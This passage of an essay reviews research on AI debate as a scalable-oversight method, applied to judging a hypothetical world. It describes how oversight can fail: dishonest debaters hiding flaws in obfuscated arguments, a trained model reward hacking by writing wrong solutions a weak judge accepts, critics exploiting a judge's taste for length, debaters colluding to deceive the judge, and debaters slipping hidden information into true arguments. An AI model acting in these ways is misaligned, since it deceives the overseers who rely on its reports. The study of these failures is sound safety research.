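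Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below some very large number, with a judge who only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime. They also prove a more general result. A judge who can make only quick calculations, and hears from one adviser, can settle questions in NP by checking certificates. Adding a critic allows the judge to settle whether the defender has a claim that survives every objection, and further rounds allow harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfectly played debates can answer every question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long the computer takes. *PSPACE* includes NP and co-NP, so in principle debate can establish either that a record contains a hell or that it contains none.

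The judge also has little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for any question such debates can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of binary digits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. One debater writes out a calculation, the other points to a mistake, and the judge looks only at that step and its inputs. If the calculation has about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 digits, 20 to identify the disputed step and 3 to check it.

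These results assume perfect debaters and evidence that nobody can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. If W is a possible future, the reader has to look up the last town in a record or a model, so a debate, like a proof, can't reveal hells that the record or model leaves out.

Halving also assumes that the values of the two halves add up to the value of the whole. If a crime in one half of the world has its punishment in the other, the defender has to make a separate claim about the pair, and the reader may have to visit two towns to check it. This is manageable for crimes and punishments, but not if any group of towns might have a value of its own.

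Irving and colleagues ran a small debate experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that could see only six pixels of each picture. Two programs, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose pixels that would mislead the judge. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the two programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% if the dishonest one didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. So a reader with two rival summarisers should get each of them to commit to a verdict on W before either presents any evidence.

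### Flaws that nobody can find

In the dispute about the towns, the critic always knew which half contained a false claim. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people about physics problems in which the honest side didn't know which part of an argument was false. Dishonest debaters could often construct long arguments with a fatal mistake that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call these *obfuscated arguments*.

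They illustrate the problem with a large number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, which may be extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater arguing that the number is prime can pick some number X and claim that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but doesn't know which, and has the same problem each time the dishonest debater splits a range again.

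The same thing could happen with W. Suppose the critic has good indirect evidence that W's total is negative but doesn't know where the 100 hells are. A critic who picks a half at random in each round will end up at a roughly random town, which has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being a hell. The reader will almost always find a pleasant town and wrongly decide in favour of the defender.

The judge can't solve this by siding with any critic who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say that about a sound argument. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument is trustworthy only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many flaws. They think many important decisions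 can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a way for an honest debater to win without unlimited computing power. The defender has to write out the full argument, in steps that a human could judge, instead of revealing only the parts under dispute. An honest critic can then go through it and point to a bad step. For W, this would mean a complete register of towns with the evidence for each value. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that an AI might reach an answer by a short calculation and yet be unable to write it out in steps a human could judge, because that version would be far too long.

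*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but changes the critic's job. The defender, called the prover, still divides a claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, now gives a probability for each claim instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. This is hard to do if the prover has hidden a flaw so well that even the prover can't find it.

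Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is usually off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the estimator is off by about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

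However, the estimator can also beat some good arguments by assigning a little doubt to each of many claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects this.) Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove their majority, which gives ρ = 4.

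We can apply the same measure to a world where all million towns are worth +1 but any town could have been worth −20,000. If the argument that the total is positive makes a separate claim about each town, only 50 of the million claims have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 20,000. If no town could be worth less than −10, ρ would be about 11. The reward the theorem guarantees an honest prover shrinks rapidly as ρ grows, so this method, like random visits, works much better when no small part of a world can outweigh the rest. The method errs towards rejecting unstable arguments, which protects readers from hellworlds but may also lead them to reject some excellent worlds.

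### How well judges do

Researchers have tested debate in a setting that resembles reading about W. A judge answers questions about a story that only the debaters can read. The judge sees their arguments, along with quotations that software has checked against the story. When Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters in 2023, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in *consultancy*, where the judge questions a single expert who has to defend the wrong answer in half of the cases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in those consultancies made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

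Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly and weaker AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

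The early successes therefore seem to come largely from giving judges evidence they lacked. This is encouraging, because a reader who can't see W also lacks evidence. But the judges could rely on the quotations, and a reader who can't check any facts about W has nothing equivalent.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that judges' accuracy is the wrong way to compare debate with consultancy. One problem is that the experiments force half of the consultants to defend a false answer, whereas a real summariser chooses what to claim. Readers need to know whether a debate makes honesty the better choice for the summariser, and a judge's accuracy doesn't always show this.

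In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judges had no hidden text to learn about.

In this study, 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the subject.

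| Judges | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped people more than consultancy did, but their accuracy after debate was 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started about ten points behind the consultancy group, so chance may account for some of its improvement. Combining several people's votes worked better, but letting them discuss the debate afterwards didn't help.

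The results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could have been chance. In panels of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. Readers who let AIs judge a debate about W should therefore use several different models and count their votes without making them agree.

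Training an AI to win debates can also change how it behaves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions and those verdicts serving as the reward. With no critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

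In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for explaining difficult points. They think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. A critic that fooled readers of summaries in this way would make every world look terrible to them.

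*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied what happens as the gap between the AIs and their overseer grows. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four games tested at a given gap, but all four rates fell as the overseen AI became stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* also warns that advanced debaters might collude to deceive the judge. Milgrom and Roberts's result wouldn't protect a naive reader from that, because the debaters' interests would no longer be opposed.

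### Debating what is good

The experiments on stories, science and mathematics all had answer keys, so researchers could count the judges' mistakes. Nobody has an answer key for the value of a world. Kenton and colleagues list value judgements and trade-offs among the tasks where people most need methods like debate, but they chose mathematics because they could measure success there.

The experiments are most relevant when a disagreement over W is about facts. If the reader already thinks torture is terrible and the debaters disagree about whether people in a certain town are being tortured, the question is like one about a hidden story. A debate may help if the reader can check some of the evidence.

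The theorems about debate are much less relevant when the debaters agree on the facts. If they disagree only about whether it is good for two people to merge into a single mind, the reader could visit every town in W without finding out who is right. In the theory, a human judges questions like this at the end of the debate, and the theorems assume that this judgement is correct. They can show that a debate will reach the verdict that follows from the reader's judgements, but not that those judgements are right.

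Irving and colleagues thought someone could reasonably believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because people might not give up mistaken moral feelings. They suggested testing whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased. Carro and colleagues' experiment is similar in that many judges began with false beliefs, but those beliefs were about matters such as whether supersonic airliners had ever existed, which people may hold less firmly than moral beliefs.

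Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can change what a reader values. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win with many sets of true arguments, so it can choose among them for some other purpose. In their mathematical model, a debater uses small biases in its answers to pass on information about an unrelated question while keeping a good chance of winning, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, a debater might win an argument about whether people in W are healthy by choosing true examples that also make merging seem attractive, and the critic would have no false claim to challenge.

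Barnes and Christiano met a simpler version of this problem, in which each claim was true but the claims together were misleading. They let the honest debater dispute both whether each claim was true and whether the claims supported the answer. This helps when the misleading impression concerns the question under debate. To catch an attempt to change the reader's view of merging, the rules would also have to let the critic object to effects on the reader's views of other questions.

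Varying the presentation is as useful for testing debates as for testing single summaries, and it doesn't require knowing the correct verdict. Separate groups of people can judge the same dispute with different debaters and a different speaking order. If the groups accept the same facts but reach opposite verdicts on W, the reader shouldn't rely on any one of the debates. If the groups all agree, they may still be wrong, especially if the debaters are copies of one AI and have all missed the same 100 towns.
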